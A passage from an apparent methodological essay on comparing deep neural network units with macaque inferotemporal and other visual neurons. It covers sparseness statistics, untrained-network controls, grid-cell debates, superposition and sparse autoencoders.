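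The size of this effect is uncertain because each group had three animals. The 95% confidence interval for the difference corresponds to an increase of about 28% to 100%. The study also compared different animals instead of following the same ones through training, and Sörensen and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found little or no change. Still, trained and untrained monkeys may provide different targets, and it is not obvious which a network trained on 1,000 categories of photographs should match. One way to find out is to train the network on the monkeys' task too. Sörensen and colleagues did this with network models of the visual pathway, and the changes in the networks' IT-like responses closely approximated the differences between the two groups of animals.

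Training may also partly explain an unusually strong sensitivity to position. DiCarlo and Maunsell trained monkeys to identify shapes only about 0.6 degrees wide. The median neuron's response differed by about 60% between positions within 1.5 degrees of the centre of gaze, although standard methods indicate that these neurons respond over regions 10 to 30 degrees across. Position had little effect on the neurons' order of preference among the shapes. DiCarlo and Maunsell suggest that the cause could be extensive experience with shapes at fixed positions, the small size of the shapes, or the presence of other shapes nearby.

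### Degrees and pixels

If the small size of the shapes is the cause, a researcher repeating the test on a network has to know how many pixels correspond to 0.6 degrees. There is no correct answer, because VGG-16 takes images 224 pixels wide but nothing in the network determines how much of a monkey's visual field they cover. Shi and colleagues showed images 3.9 degrees wide, while those of Sörensen and colleagues covered the central 8 degrees. Fitting each to the network's full input gives about 57 and 28 pixels per degree, respectively. The preferred size of a unit that responds best to an object 56 pixels wide is therefore about 1 degree on the first scale and 2 degrees on the second.

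Expressing bandwidth in octaves removes this ambiguity, but the measurement is still limited by the range of sizes tested. The widest range that Tanaka shows for an IT neuron covered about 6 octaves. Covering 6 octaves in VGG-16 would require shrinking an object that fills the input to 3.5 pixels, which is too small to recognize. Broadly tuned units and neurons can both respond beyond the range tested, but that range differs between them, so the upper ends of the two histograms are not comparable.

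The monkey's equivalent of pixels per degree is not fixed either. DiCarlo and Maunsell note that visual acuity falls to between 40% and 60% of its central value only 1.5 degrees from the centre of gaze. As an object grows on the screen, more of it falls where the monkey sees less sharply, whereas the network receives every part of the image at the same resolution.

A researcher could set the scale using one property, such as the finest detail that the monkey and the network can each distinguish, and then test the match on another. This would be safer than trying several scales and keeping the one on which the network best resembles IT, because choosing the scale that way would make a match easier to get and therefore less informative.

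### Variation between animals as a yardstick

A defender of the comparison can reply that a reference need not be perfect. If researchers measure the same statistic in several animals, they can see how much it normally varies. A network would then count as different from IT only if it differed from the animals by more than they differ from one another. Some methods for comparing individual neurons already use a baseline of this kind, based on how well one monkey's responses predict another's.

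This handles chance differences between animals well, and also differences in experience if the sample includes animals with different histories. It does not deal with errors that all the animals share. In the study by Tang and colleagues, the two monkeys had similar values for population sparseness, 0.49% and 0.42%, but both were about a tenth of what earlier electrode studies had implied. A range based only on electrode recordings could have been similarly narrow but centered on a very different value. A network within that range would have matched what electrodes detect, which may differ from what the whole population does.

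Shared errors therefore have to be handled differently, by processing the network's responses the way the experimenters processed the neurons'. Matching the sampling means discarding units that an electrode search would have missed. Matching the timing means either using a network whose responses develop over time or stating in advance which part of the neural response the network's single value should match.

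Inferotemporal cortex also becomes a less useful reference as the animals sampled become more varied. If the sample combined the trained and untrained monkeys of Sörensen and colleagues, a network with selectivity anywhere between 0.029 and 0.048 would pass, even if it resembled neither group. Measuring the two groups separately gives narrower targets, but it requires several animals for each kind of experience, and Lehky and colleagues measured sparseness in only two.

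## When is a match evidence, and what else could produce it?

Tripp found that network units were close to IT neurons in population sparseness and size bandwidth, but not in single-unit selectivity or responses to clutter. Even a perfect match would be hard to interpret without knowing how often networks match IT when the claim in question is false. A match supports a claim only to the extent that it is likelier if the claim is true than if it is false:

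odds after the match = odds before × (probability of a match if the claim is true / probability if it is false)

Suppose a researcher gives a claim even odds of being true. If a match has a probability of 0.9 under the claim and 0.8 under its rivals, seeing the match raises the researcher's belief in the claim from 50% to about 53%. If the probability under the rivals is 0.1 instead, belief rises to 90%. The network could resemble the brain equally closely in both cases.

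A mismatch is also evidence, and it is more informative than a match when almost any network would pass the test. If a match has probability 0.9 when the claim is true and 0.8 when it is false, the probabilities of a mismatch are 0.1 and 0.2, so a mismatch lowers belief in the claim from 50% to 33%.

The probability of a match if the claim is false is an average over the rival explanations, weighted by their plausibility, so a single rival can make a match weak evidence. Suppose that if the claim is false, there is a 50% chance that another mechanism is producing a match every time. The probability of a match is then at least 0.5 even if the claim is false, and a match can raise belief in the claim from 50% to at most 67%.

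### Shuffling the image labels

For claims about content, a short proof shows that the distributions of selectivity and sparseness are nearly useless. Let r(i, j) be the response of unit j to image i. Now shuffle the image labels once, in the same way for every unit, so that row i contains the responses that used to be in row π(i):

r′(i, j) = r(π(i), j)

Each column still contains the same numbers, in a different order. Kurtosis, the activity fraction and the tail index do not depend on order, so every unit keeps the same selectivity. Each row has moved as a whole, so its sparseness is also the same, though it now belongs to a different image. The shuffle therefore leaves both histograms unchanged.

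Shuffling the image labels changes which images appear to drive each unit. Suppose a unit responds with 8 to a face, 1 to a chair and 0 to a tree. If the shuffle swaps the labels "face" and "tree", the apparent face unit becomes an apparent tree unit with the same selectivity. A match with IT in these statistics is equally likely under either label, so it is not evidence for one over the other.

The proof also covers the dimensionality estimates, because a shared shuffle does not change which units' responses rise and fall together. It covers size tolerance if the researcher relabels the objects the same way at every size. If the relabeling swaps the star and the disc, for example, a unit that preferred the star at every size will then prefer the disc at every size, so its tolerance is unchanged.

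The distributions can still rule out some labels if we know separately what the images contain. If 200 of the 806 photographs contained a face, a unit that was active for only eight photographs could not be a reliable face detector. But if a unit was active for 200 photographs, the distributions would not show whether those were the ones with faces.

The shuffle does not affect claims about format, such as the claim that each image strongly activates about one unit in twenty. But a researcher can check these claims in the network's response matrix, without recordings from a monkey. Comparing the network with IT is useful only if the claim is that the two have a similar format.

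### IT-like tuning without vision

A model can have the tuning statistics of IT without processing images. *An empirical model of activity in macaque inferior temporal cortex* (Khan and Tripp, 2017) compiles results from the electrophysiology literature into a statistical model of IT responses. The model approximates IT neurons' tuning curves for size, position, orientation, occlusion and clutter, and how much these curves vary between neurons. It also covers object selectivity in the early and late phases of the response.

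Khan and Tripp's model gets the properties of each stimulus from a simulator of physical scenes, so it does not have to work out an object's size or position from pixels. They call the model "purely descriptive" and write that it has little explanatory power. It would match IT on the statistics they built into it, but this would not be evidence that it recognises objects the way IT does.

AlexNet learned from photographs and had no access to tuning curves, so this explanation is implausible for it. It could become plausible for later networks, because Khan and Tripp suggest using their model as a source of labelled data for optimising and validating mechanistic models. If engineers train a network on such data, IT-like tuning is part of its training target, and a later match on the same statistics would show only that the training worked.

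### What rectified noise can match

Ordinary network components can produce IT-like values by themselves. Rectification, for example, sets a unit's output to zero when its total input is negative. If that input is just noise, normally distributed around zero, the rectified responses have an excess kurtosis of about 2.4, not far from the median of 1.88 for single IT neurons.

If the unit responds only to inputs more than 0.64 standard deviations above the mean, its responses have an excess kurtosis of about 9.6. A large population of such units with independent noise has the same expected population sparseness, which is almost equal to the IT median of 9.61, even though the units have learned nothing and do not respond to anything in the images.

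The noise matches IT on one measure of sparseness but clearly differs on another, the activity-fraction index S. S is about 0.68 for the units with the lower threshold and 0.84 for those with the higher one, while the corresponding IT medians are 0.29 for single neurons and 0.56 for the population.

Pooling changes sparseness too, whatever pattern a unit detects. If a filter is active at 5% of positions and a pooling unit takes the largest response from four independent positions, the pooling unit is active 19% of the time. With nine positions, it is active 37% of the time.

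The researcher's own processing can have similar effects, as with Tripp's selection of units by peak response and the normalisation that Dong and Hu applied to VGG-19. A match may therefore be likely under the rival explanations, and researchers have to measure how likely. None of this proves that rectification, pooling or processing caused a particular published match.

### Networks with random weights

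An untrained network has the same architecture as a trained one but random weights. If it matches IT equally well, the trained network's match is not evidence that it learned anything brain-like. For example, an untrained VGG-16 showed averaging in clutter and correlated sparseness.

Random networks can even contain units that seem to detect faces. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2021) reports that, across 100 random networks, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units in the fifth convolutional layer responded significantly more to faces than to other images. At the threshold used (p < 0.001), chance alone would produce no more than about 43 such units. The share of face-selective units rose from 0.008% in the first layer to 0.579% in the fifth, so an apparent build-up of face selectivity across layers does not require training.

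*Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* reaches the opposite conclusion, that category-selective units emerge in trained networks but not in untrained ones. It used a far stricter threshold, requiring a unit's response to its preferred category to exceed its response to every other category at p = 7 × 10⁻¹².

The two findings are compatible if architecture alone produces weak preferences for faces and strong preferences require training. The images also differed, so the threshold may not fully explain the disagreement. Units in both trained and untrained networks may be correctly labeled "face units" in the narrow sense that they respond more to faces. But at the weaker threshold, the label is poor evidence that a network has learned to detect faces.

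Studies that predict brain responses from network activity disagree about how much training adds. Truzzi and Cusack (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain*, attributed more of the similarity between AlexNet and IT to architecture than to learned weights. More recently, Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner tested dozens of wide, randomly initialised networks against recordings from monkeys and humans. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, some convolutional designs came close to classic pretrained models.

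Training made a larger difference in *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025). A trained AlexNet's predictions of ventral pathway activity had a correlation of 0.180 with the measured activity, compared with 0.091 for an untrained version. The untrained network therefore explained about a quarter as much variance. The benefit may be smaller for V1, where *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) reports that supervised training improved predictions only modestly over random weights.

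Architecture seems to account for much of the variation in these results, since a wide random network can do far better than a random AlexNet. Researchers can also choose an architecture for its resemblance to the brain. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* describes an evolutionary search that selected convolutional designs by how well they matched brain data. With random weights, the resulting networks scored higher than pretrained classifiers. Because they were selected for this match, it isn't independent evidence that they work like the brain.

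### A signature of higher visual areas

Neurons in V2 and V4 respond more strongly to images with the complex regularities of natural textures than to noise with the same spatial frequencies. V1 neurons show this preference weakly or not at all. *Deep Learning Predicts Correlation between a Functional Signature of Higher Visual Areas* (2017) examined what produces this preference in networks.

The team made 1,000 pairs of images from natural textures. In each pair, one image preserved the correlations between the outputs of V1-like filters at different positions, scales and orientations. The other kept only the original's mix of spatial frequencies. For each unit, they calculated:

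modulation index = (response to texture − response to noise) / (response to texture + response to noise)

The average index was close to zero in the first layers of AlexNet, a 19-layer VGG network and SHMAX, and well above zero in their higher layers. AlexNet and the VGG network learned to classify photographs, while SHMAX learned without labels, by reconstructing its input from a few active units. Since this pattern appeared with both kinds of learning, finding it in a network is almost no evidence of which kind produced it.

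The signature was associated with sparse firing. In versions of SHMAX and AlexNet trained with different levels of sparseness in particular layers, the average modulation index rose with sparseness. Replacing AlexNet's rectification with a smooth function that produces fewer zeros reduced both sparseness and the index. The size of the image region that each unit covers did not explain the signature, and neither did training on natural images, since small networks trained on the noise images still preferred textures.

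But sparseness was not sufficient to produce the signature. Networks with random weights and similar sparseness did not show it, and the first layers of trained networks were sparse but showed little of it. The signature is therefore evidence of learning in a layered network, though it hardly distinguishes between ways of learning.

Part of the link with sparseness may come from the formula. If a unit's inputs are 10 for the texture and 9 for the noise, its index is 1/19, or about 0.05. Subtracting a threshold of 8 leaves responses of 2 and 1 and an index of 0.33. With a threshold of 9, the index is 1. Raising the threshold makes the unit sparser and its index more extreme without changing its underlying preference. This fits the team's finding that sparser units had more extreme indices in both directions, with some strongly preferring noise. It does not explain why the average index was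 positive, and the contrast with random networks matters for that question.

### Grid cells as a parallel case

Navigation researchers have long disputed what a match in tuning means. Grid cells, in the medial entorhinal cortex, fire when an animal is at any point of a hexagonal lattice across the floor. Researchers link them to path integration, tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements. Several teams trained networks to do path integration, found grid-like units, and concluded that the task gives rise to grid cells.

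Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) made a detailed case for this in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*. They trained networks to take in an animal's velocity and output its position through simulated place cells, each active around one location. Many units developed regular hexagonal firing patterns, and with suitable training the networks could also track position outside the training arena.

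*No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) tested how generally this happens by training more than 11,000 networks with different architectures, training settings and ways of reporting position. Most learned to locate the animal to within 10 centimetres in a square arena 2.2 metres wide, but few developed grid-like units, even though a single unit above the threshold was enough for a network to count as having them.

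Whether grids appeared depended on the target that the network had to reproduce. They appeared when the target was simulated place cells that each had a surrounding ring of suppression, and then only for a narrow range of settings. They did not appear when the target was a pair of coordinates, or place cells whose activity simply fell off with distance. The width of the place cells set the spacing of the grid. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the place cells varied widths and several locations each, as in real animals, the networks located the animal just as well but had no grid cells.

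Such targets produce grids because the ring of suppression concentrates their spatial variation at one scale. To reproduce the targets efficiently, units learn patterns that repeat at that scale, and preventing negative activity favours hexagonal patterns. Sorscher and colleagues give this explanation and report that both the suppression and the constraint on activity are essential. They also obtained hexagonal grids by training a feedforward network on the same targets, without any path integration. By the likelihood rule, hexagonal tuning is therefore weak evidence that a network does path integration.

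The two groups still disagreed about how to interpret these facts. Sorscher's group replied that their theory already predicted which targets would produce grids, and that the result was robust to the width of the place cells. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, answered that the reply had tested only widths of 11 to 13 centimetres, whereas grids often disappeared at widths between 8 and 20 centimetres. They also said they objected to choosing targets that produce grids and then presenting the grids as a natural result of path integration, not to fine-tuning.

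Dorrell and Whittington (2026) review the debate in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* They consider the need for fine-tuning "clearly not fatal", because the brain could use the right settings. They consider the targets a more serious problem, because place cells with a ring of suppression fit the recordings less well than simple place cells. But they conclude that networks robustly learn grid cells when they must perform path integration, encode position and obey biological constraints such as low, nonnegative firing rates. This is compatible with the finding that the task alone is rarely enough, although the exact constraints are still uncertain. Dorrell's own models are among those the review favours.

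The review also identifies lattice alignment as a more informative statistic than hexagonal tuning. In the brain, neighbouring grid cells form modules whose lattices all have the same orientation. Models that encode position without path integration produce hexagonal cells whose lattices fall into two groups, rotated by 30 degrees from each other. Adding path integration aligns them. Alignment is therefore much better evidence for path integration than hexagonal tuning is.

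Even a network that does path integration and has grid cells may use them differently from the brain. In some trained networks, units tuned to parallel bands across the floor seem to do the path integration instead, and the networks can still path-integrate without their grid cells. Dorrell and Whittington contrast this with the leading model of the brain's circuit, in which grid cells are essential to path integration.

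Some reported grid cells may not have grid patterns. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, found grid-like behaviour in feedforward networks trained on tasks unrelated to space. If they are right, such behaviour is not specific to navigation. But smoothed random noise can also look somewhat grid-like, and Sorscher and colleagues found that the units of one prominent earlier network scored no higher than such noise. A researcher who compares units only with real grid cells could easily miss this.

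### Controls for a comparison with IT

Researchers can design a control for each rival explanation and use it to estimate how likely a match is when the claim is false. For example, if 80 of 100 untrained networks match IT on a statistic, the probability of a match without learning is about 0.8. The probability of a match when the claim is true is harder to estimate, because it requires networks in which the claim is known to be true. For claims about content, researchers could build small networks whose units have known functions.

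**Untrained networks** used as controls should have the same architecture as the trained network, see the same images and go through the same selection of units. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* used this kind of control for human IT, testing nine architectures both with random weights and after training. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) varied the architecture, training method and type of images separately.

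The result of this control can depend on the size of the test images. Leutenegger (2026), in *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment*, reports that a single pass through the training images reduced a network's similarity to human V1 by 25% to 90%, depending on the learning rule. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) also found that an untrained network was more similar to V1, but only when the test images were 224 pixels wide. At 32 pixels, the size used in training, the trained and untrained networks were equally similar to V1. The paper therefore rejects the inference that training damages the early layers.

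Normalisation layers rescale a unit's activity using averages collected during training. An untrained network has not collected any, so by default these layers do nothing. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) traces the apparent advantage of untrained networks to this default. A fair control would first run images through the untrained network to collect the averages. These results concern V1 and brain imaging, but the same choices arise in any comparison with IT.

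Shuffling the image labels in the same way for every unit tests whether a statistic depends on image content. If the statistic does not change, a match with inferotemporal cortex cannot support a claim about what a unit represents. Shuffling each unit's responses separately preserves every unit's selectivity but breaks the relationships between units. If population sparseness stays the same after this shuffle, it reflects only the distributions of individual units' responses, not how the units divide the images among themselves.

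If a descriptive model that does not process images matches IT as well as the network does, the statistic is not evidence about how the network processes images. Rectified noise is a simple example of such a model, and Khan and Tripp's model is a more elaborate one. Recordings from V4 are also useful because they show which statistics, such as average sparseness, do not distinguish V4 from IT.

A match is stronger evidence when it covers several statistics fixed in advance. A single value is easy to match by accident. Rectified noise, for example, matches on kurtosis. But the number of matches can also be misleading if the statistics overlap. Suppose each of three statistics has a 0.9 probability of matching if the claim is true and 0.5 if a rival is true. If the statistics are independent, three matches raise belief in the claim from 50% to 85%. If all three measure nearly the same thing,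 they count as one match and raise it only to 64%. Kurtosis and the activity fraction partly overlap, because they use the same responses but weight them differently.

Researchers also need to choose the layer, the units and the criterion for a match before they see the results. Suppose a layer has a 0.9 probability of matching if the claim is true and 0.3 if a rival explanation is true. A match in one layer chosen beforehand raises belief in the claim from 50% to 75%. If the researcher instead tries six layers and counts a match in any of them, the probability of a match under the rival explanation rises to 0.88 if the layers are independent, and belief in the claim reaches only 53%. Layers of the same network are not independent, so trying six would weaken the evidence less than this.

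Leaving out failures can be worse, because it can reverse the conclusion. With the three independent statistics above, two matches and one mismatch lower belief from 50% to 39%, but reporting only the two matches would make it appear to rise to 76%.

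## Are individual units the right thing to compare?

Single-unit selectivity describes one column of a response matrix, so comparing a network with IT on this measure makes sense only if single units are meaningful parts of the network. Many units are hard to describe as detectors of any one thing. Interpretability researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) gives the example of a unit that responds strongly to parts of both cats and cars.

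### More features than units

A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units by spreading features over shared units. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, write this as:

y = A × z

Here z lists the strengths of n features in an image, y lists the responses of m units, and m is smaller than n. Each column of the matrix A is one feature's direction, the pattern of activity that the feature produces across the units.

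Suppose two units represent three features, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), where negative numbers mean activity below a baseline. A later layer can read out a feature by multiplying each unit's activity by the matching number in the feature's direction and adding the products. When only the first feature is present, the totals are 1 for that feature and −0.5 for each of the others, so a layer that ignores negative totals detects only the first feature. When all three features are present, their directions cancel and both units stay at baseline, just as they would if the image contained none of them.

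Superposition therefore works only if few features occur together. Liu and colleagues draw on compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If at most k of the n features are present in any image and the mixing is random, the number of units needed to recover every feature exactly is roughly proportional to k × ln(n/k). With 10 of 1,000 features present, that is about 46 times a constant. The layer can then keep all the information even though no single unit corresponds to a feature.

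A neuron that responds to several rare and complex features would also respond to many photographs. This weakens Lehky and colleagues' argument that IT neurons must respond to fairly simple features because ordinary photographs can drive them close to their maximum responses.

### The same layer on different axes

We can think of a layer's activity as a point in a space with one axis per unit. Rotating the axes changes what each unit responds to but leaves the arrangement of the images intact. In the table, units A and B detect faces and wheels. Units C and D result from rotating the two axes by 45 degrees:

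C = (A + B) / √2 and D = (A − B) / √2

| Image contains | Share of images | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A face | 10% | 10 | 0 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| A wheel | 10% | 0 | 10 | 7.1 | −7.1 |
| Neither | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Excess kurtosis of the unit | | 5.1 | 5.1 | 0.25 | 2.0 |

The distance between a face image and a wheel image is 14.1 in both versions, and each is 10 away from an image with neither. Linear readout works equally well in both, because (C + D)/√2 gives back A and (C − D)/√2 gives back B. The versions differ only in how their units are described. A and B each respond to only one category and have a kurtosis of 5.1, while C responds to both faces and wheels and has a kurtosis close to zero. D's negative responses don't affect the comparison, because adding a large enough constant to all of D's responses would remove the negative values without changing its kurtosis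 or the distances.

Population sparseness depends on the axes too. A rotation preserves the sum of the squared responses to an image but divides it differently among the units. The participation ratio is unaffected because it depends only on the variance along each of the layer's principal components, which a rotation doesn't change.

When a unit adds up n independent, equally strong features, its excess kurtosis is a single feature's excess kurtosis divided by n. If each feature is either present or absent and occurs in 10% of images, a unit that mixes three of them has a kurtosis of 1.7, close to the IT median of 1.88. A unit that detects one feature present in about 15% of images has the same kurtosis. Kurtosis cannot distinguish between these two units, so if features are spread over units, a match with IT may reflect similar mixing as much as similar features.

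### Unmixing with a sparse autoencoder

Researchers try to undo the mixing with sparse autoencoders. A common type performs this calculation on a layer's activity y:

reconstruction of y = D × TopK(E × y)

The matrix E turns the activity into a much longer list of numbers, one for each learned feature. TopK keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero. D rebuilds the original activity as a weighted sum of the remaining features' directions. Training adjusts E and D to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible over many images. Researchers can then examine which images activate each feature. Features are often easier to describe than individual units.

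These features could be compared with IT instead of the units, but their sparseness is largely a product of the method. If TopK keeps 32 of 16,384 features, at most 0.2% of them are active for any image, so the activity-fraction index S is at least 0.998 whatever the network has learned. On average, a feature is also active for at most 0.2% of images, although the method doesn't fix how much features vary around this average.

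A researcher could even choose k to match IT. If the active features were equally strong, keeping about 7% of all features active would give a population kurtosis close to the IT median of 9.61. A match produced this way would be weak evidence that the network resembles IT.

Sparse autoencoders also do not recover one canonical set of features. Liu and colleagues cite earlier findings that autoencoders trained on identical data can learn different features, and they mention feature splitting, in which one general feature becomes several specific ones. Suppose one autoencoder finds a "dog" feature that is active for 4% of images, and a larger one finds four "breed" features that are each active for 1%. If every feature is either fully active or silent, kurtosis rises from 20 to 95, although the network is the same. Comparing the features' selectivity with that of IT neurons would therefore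 require a reason to prefer one autoencoder over the other.

### How mixing hides similarity

Longon and colleagues examined what superposition does to one-to-one comparisons between units. Suppose a unit in one network mixes n uncorrelated features equally, and each unit in the other network represents just one. The best available partner for the mixed unit represents one of its n features, and their correlation is:

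correlation = 1/√n

For three features, this correlation is about 0.58, even though both networks represent all three. If both networks mix features, the correlation depends on which features the two units share. A unit that combines features 1 and 2 has a correlation of 0.5 with one that combines features 2 and 3, if both weight their features equally.

To see whether such differences arise in training, the team built small networks to compress 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 units and then reconstruct them. Each feature had a 10% chance of being present. Networks of the same size that started from different random weights arranged their shared features differently. When the team compared how units combined the shared features, almost all units had a correlation below 0.5 with their best match in the other network.

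They then compared the networks' responses using the soft-matching score that Khosla and Williams (2023) introduced in *Soft Matching Distance*. It pairs the units of two networks to maximize the average correlation between partners, and splits units among several partners if one network is larger. Replacing units with sparse-autoencoder features raised the score substantially for the networks with 16 and 32 units, but lowered it for those with 8. Longon and colleagues suspect that the smallest networks had too few features in common.

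Results for image networks were also mixed. The team compared pairs of ResNet50 networks, and pairs of vision transformers, trained on ImageNet from different random starting weights. In ResNet50, autoencoder features lowered the score in an intermediate layer and raised it in a deep one. In the transformer, they raised the score in both layers, more so in the deeper one. This is consistent with the idea that deeper layers have more specialised features and therefore more superposition. However, no one knows the true features of these networks, and the team acknowledges that the autoencoders may have constructed new representations instead of uncovering existing ones.

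The study also used linear regression to predict responses in higher visual areas of the brain. Autoencoder features did this better than units, by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the transformer. But the responses were functional MRI measurements from people, so the improvement does not show that the features resemble single neurons in macaque IT.

It might seem safer to avoid matching units altogether and compare how two systems arrange the same images, as centered kernel alignment does. A rotation would not affect this measure, but Liu and colleagues show that superposition does. Squeezing many features into fewer units makes their directions overlap, which changes the distances between images. For two systems that represent the same n uncorrelated features through independent random mixing, the expected score is approximately:

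similarity ≈ m / (m + n)

With 1,000 features and 100 units in each system, the score is about 0.09 even though the systems represent the same features. In simulations, pairs of systems that shared only some of their features could score higher than more compressed pairs that shared all of them. Linear regression had the same problem. A low score can therefore mean either that two systems represent different features or that they mix the same features differently.

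The size of this effect in real networks is less certain. Liu and colleagues assume independent mixing, and they note that similar training could make two networks mix features in similar ways. They tested DINO and CLIP, two families of pretrained vision networks. In most cases, one network's autoencoder features predicted another network's activity better than the first network's raw activity did. But the team had trained the autoencoders jointly, so that each network's features also had to reconstruct the other's activity. This joint training could improve the predictions even without superposition.

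### Reasons to think the axes matter

We could learn almost nothing about a network from statistics of its individual units if its axes were arbitrary. Khosla and Williams object to a familiar argument that the axes are arbitrary, which is that the next layer's weights can always undo a rotation. They point out that networks rectify each unit separately. Rectifying the original units is a different operation from rectifying rotated combinations of them, so a rotated layer may have the same geometry as the original even though the network could not have computed it in the same way.

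They tested whether separately trained networks end up with similar axes. They took two networks, gradually rotated the axes of one, and measured the soft-matching score at each step. If the original axes were arbitrary, rotating them should not change the score on average. The score fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. This happened for networks with different random starting weights, for two architectures (ResNet20 and VGG16), and for networks trained on different sets of images.

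Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026), in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, found the same in two ResNet-18 networks, even among the best-matched units. Their version of the score can leave units unmatched, which matters because brain recordings usually include noisy neurons. In one simulation, the first network contained all 100 units of a reference network plus 60 units of pure noise, while the second shared only 80 of its 100 units with the reference. The original score favoured the second network (0.42 against 0.34), and the new one correctly favoured the first (0.72 against 0.65).

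The team also generated the images that most strongly excited individual units of the two ResNet-18 networks. The images were nearly identical for pairs in the best-matched 10% but clearly different for pairs in the worst-matched 10%. So only some units have close counterparts in a separately trained network.

Brains seem to share axes too. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report that axes were consistent between individuals, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brain systems and networks trained on the same kind of input. They call these axes "privileged" and found practical advantages to them, including fewer active neurons and less wiring. If this holds for single neurons in IT, comparing units with neurons is reasonable.

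Some evidence also suggests that good axes help a network do its task. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, trained 180 small networks to classify images while pushing the units of one layer either towards or away from those of a reference network. The networks pushed towards the reference classified images more accurately, whichever layer the team chose, and the difference was larger for deeper layers. This evidence is limited because a network can become less similar to the reference by representing different information as well as by rotating its axes, and either change could explain the lower accuracy.

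A mathematical argument in *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) suggests why separate networks might arrive at the same axes. It assumes that the activity of two networks matches exactly, up to a linear transformation and a constant shift, in two successive layers. A rectified unit's output has a kink where its input crosses zero. A linear transformation cannot remove the kink, so the other network must have one in the same place, and therefore a matching unit. This applies only to units whose input falls on both sides of zero across the images and whose output affects the next layer.

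From this they derive a lower limit on how many units must match:

share of matched units ≥ units the task requires / units in the layer

If the layer has 100 units and no network of the given design can solve the task using fewer than 60, then at least 60% of the layer's units have counterparts. The result is most informative for hard tasks and small networks, because this minimum percentage may be close to zero in a wide layer that solves an easy task.

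The theorem is consistent with the findings on superposition. When two networks compress the same features into too few units in different ways, their activity is generally not related by an exact linear transformation, so the theorem does not apply. Yamins and Nayebi also prove an approximate version for networks that match imperfectly. This version is closer to the situation in brain comparisons, where even good predictive mappings to macaque IT leave some variance unexplained.

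Shared axes need not be interpretable, however. Longon and colleagues point out that networks could converge on similar ways of mixing features. Two networks might each have a unit that responds to both cats and cars, and a brain might have a neuron that does the same. A match between the unit and the neuron would then be real, but labelling both "cat" would still be wrong.

A researcher could test how much the sparseness statistics depend on a network's axes by randomly rotating a layer and recalculating the statistics. In a wide layer, each rotated unit usually mixes many of the original units, which tends to bring its kurtosis close to zero. If a match with IT disappears after rotation, it depends on the network's own axes, whereas a match that survives provides little evidence about individual units.

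### Single neurons and single factors

*Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (Higgins, Chang and colleagues, 2021) provides some of the most direct evidence that the axes of IT neurons can be meaningful. It uses a β-VAE, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from it. Training also penalises information in the list beyond what reconstruction requires, which encourages each number to represent a separate factor, such as a person's age or gender. The network learns these factors without labels.

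The team compared the model's units with 159 neurons in a macaque face patch, using responses to 2,100 face images. Single neurons corresponded closely to single units of the model, and more closely than to units of the other models tested. Rotating the model's units would leave linear predictions of the neurons unchanged but would break up these one-to-one pairs, so the result is evidence about the axes themselves. It also bears on what the neurons represent, because the model's factors have recognisable meanings.

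It is unclear how far this extends to the rest of IT. The neurons came from a region specialised for faces, and faces, unlike objects in general, vary in a fairly small number of easily named ways. Even in that region, one factor per neuron may be too simple, since Shi and colleagues found a rapid switch in tuning in face patches.

### Excited by one feature, suppressed by another

A neuron with low sparseness can still have a clear description. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports that many neurons in macaque V1 and V4 fire at an elevated baseline rate, increase their firing for one visual feature and reduce it for another. The study covers no IT neurons, but it is relevant to interpreting sparseness statistics in general.

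The team used digital twins of 443 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons to predict each neuron's response to 1.2 million photographs. They measured sparseness by skewness:

skewness = mean of (r − m)³ / [mean of (r − m)²]^1.5

Skewness is zero for a symmetrical distribution and 2 for an exponential one. The team called neurons with skewness below 2 "non-sparse", which included roughly 70% of the V1 neurons and 80% of the V4 neurons. The cut-off is a matter of convenience, since skewness varied continuously from neuron to neuron.

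For the non-sparse neurons, the least exciting images had as much in common with one another as the most exciting ones did. A V4 neuron might, for example, prefer one kind of curved contour and be suppressed by a particular texture. The recordings supported the model's predictions at both extremes. A non-sparse neuron typically responded below its baseline to the test image for which the model predicted the weakest response.

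The two features matter, but they leave most of the variation in predicted responses unexplained. For non-sparse V4 neurons, an image's similarity to the most and least exciting images explained on average 23% of the variance in those responses, compared with 4% when random images were the reference points.

Unit D in the rotation example behaves like such a neuron if we add a baseline. It responds above baseline to faces, below baseline to wheels and at baseline to everything else. Its skewness is 0 and its excess kurtosis is 2.0, compared with 2.7 and 5.1 for unit A, the face detector. Unit D is much less sparse than unit A, but its description is only slightly longer.

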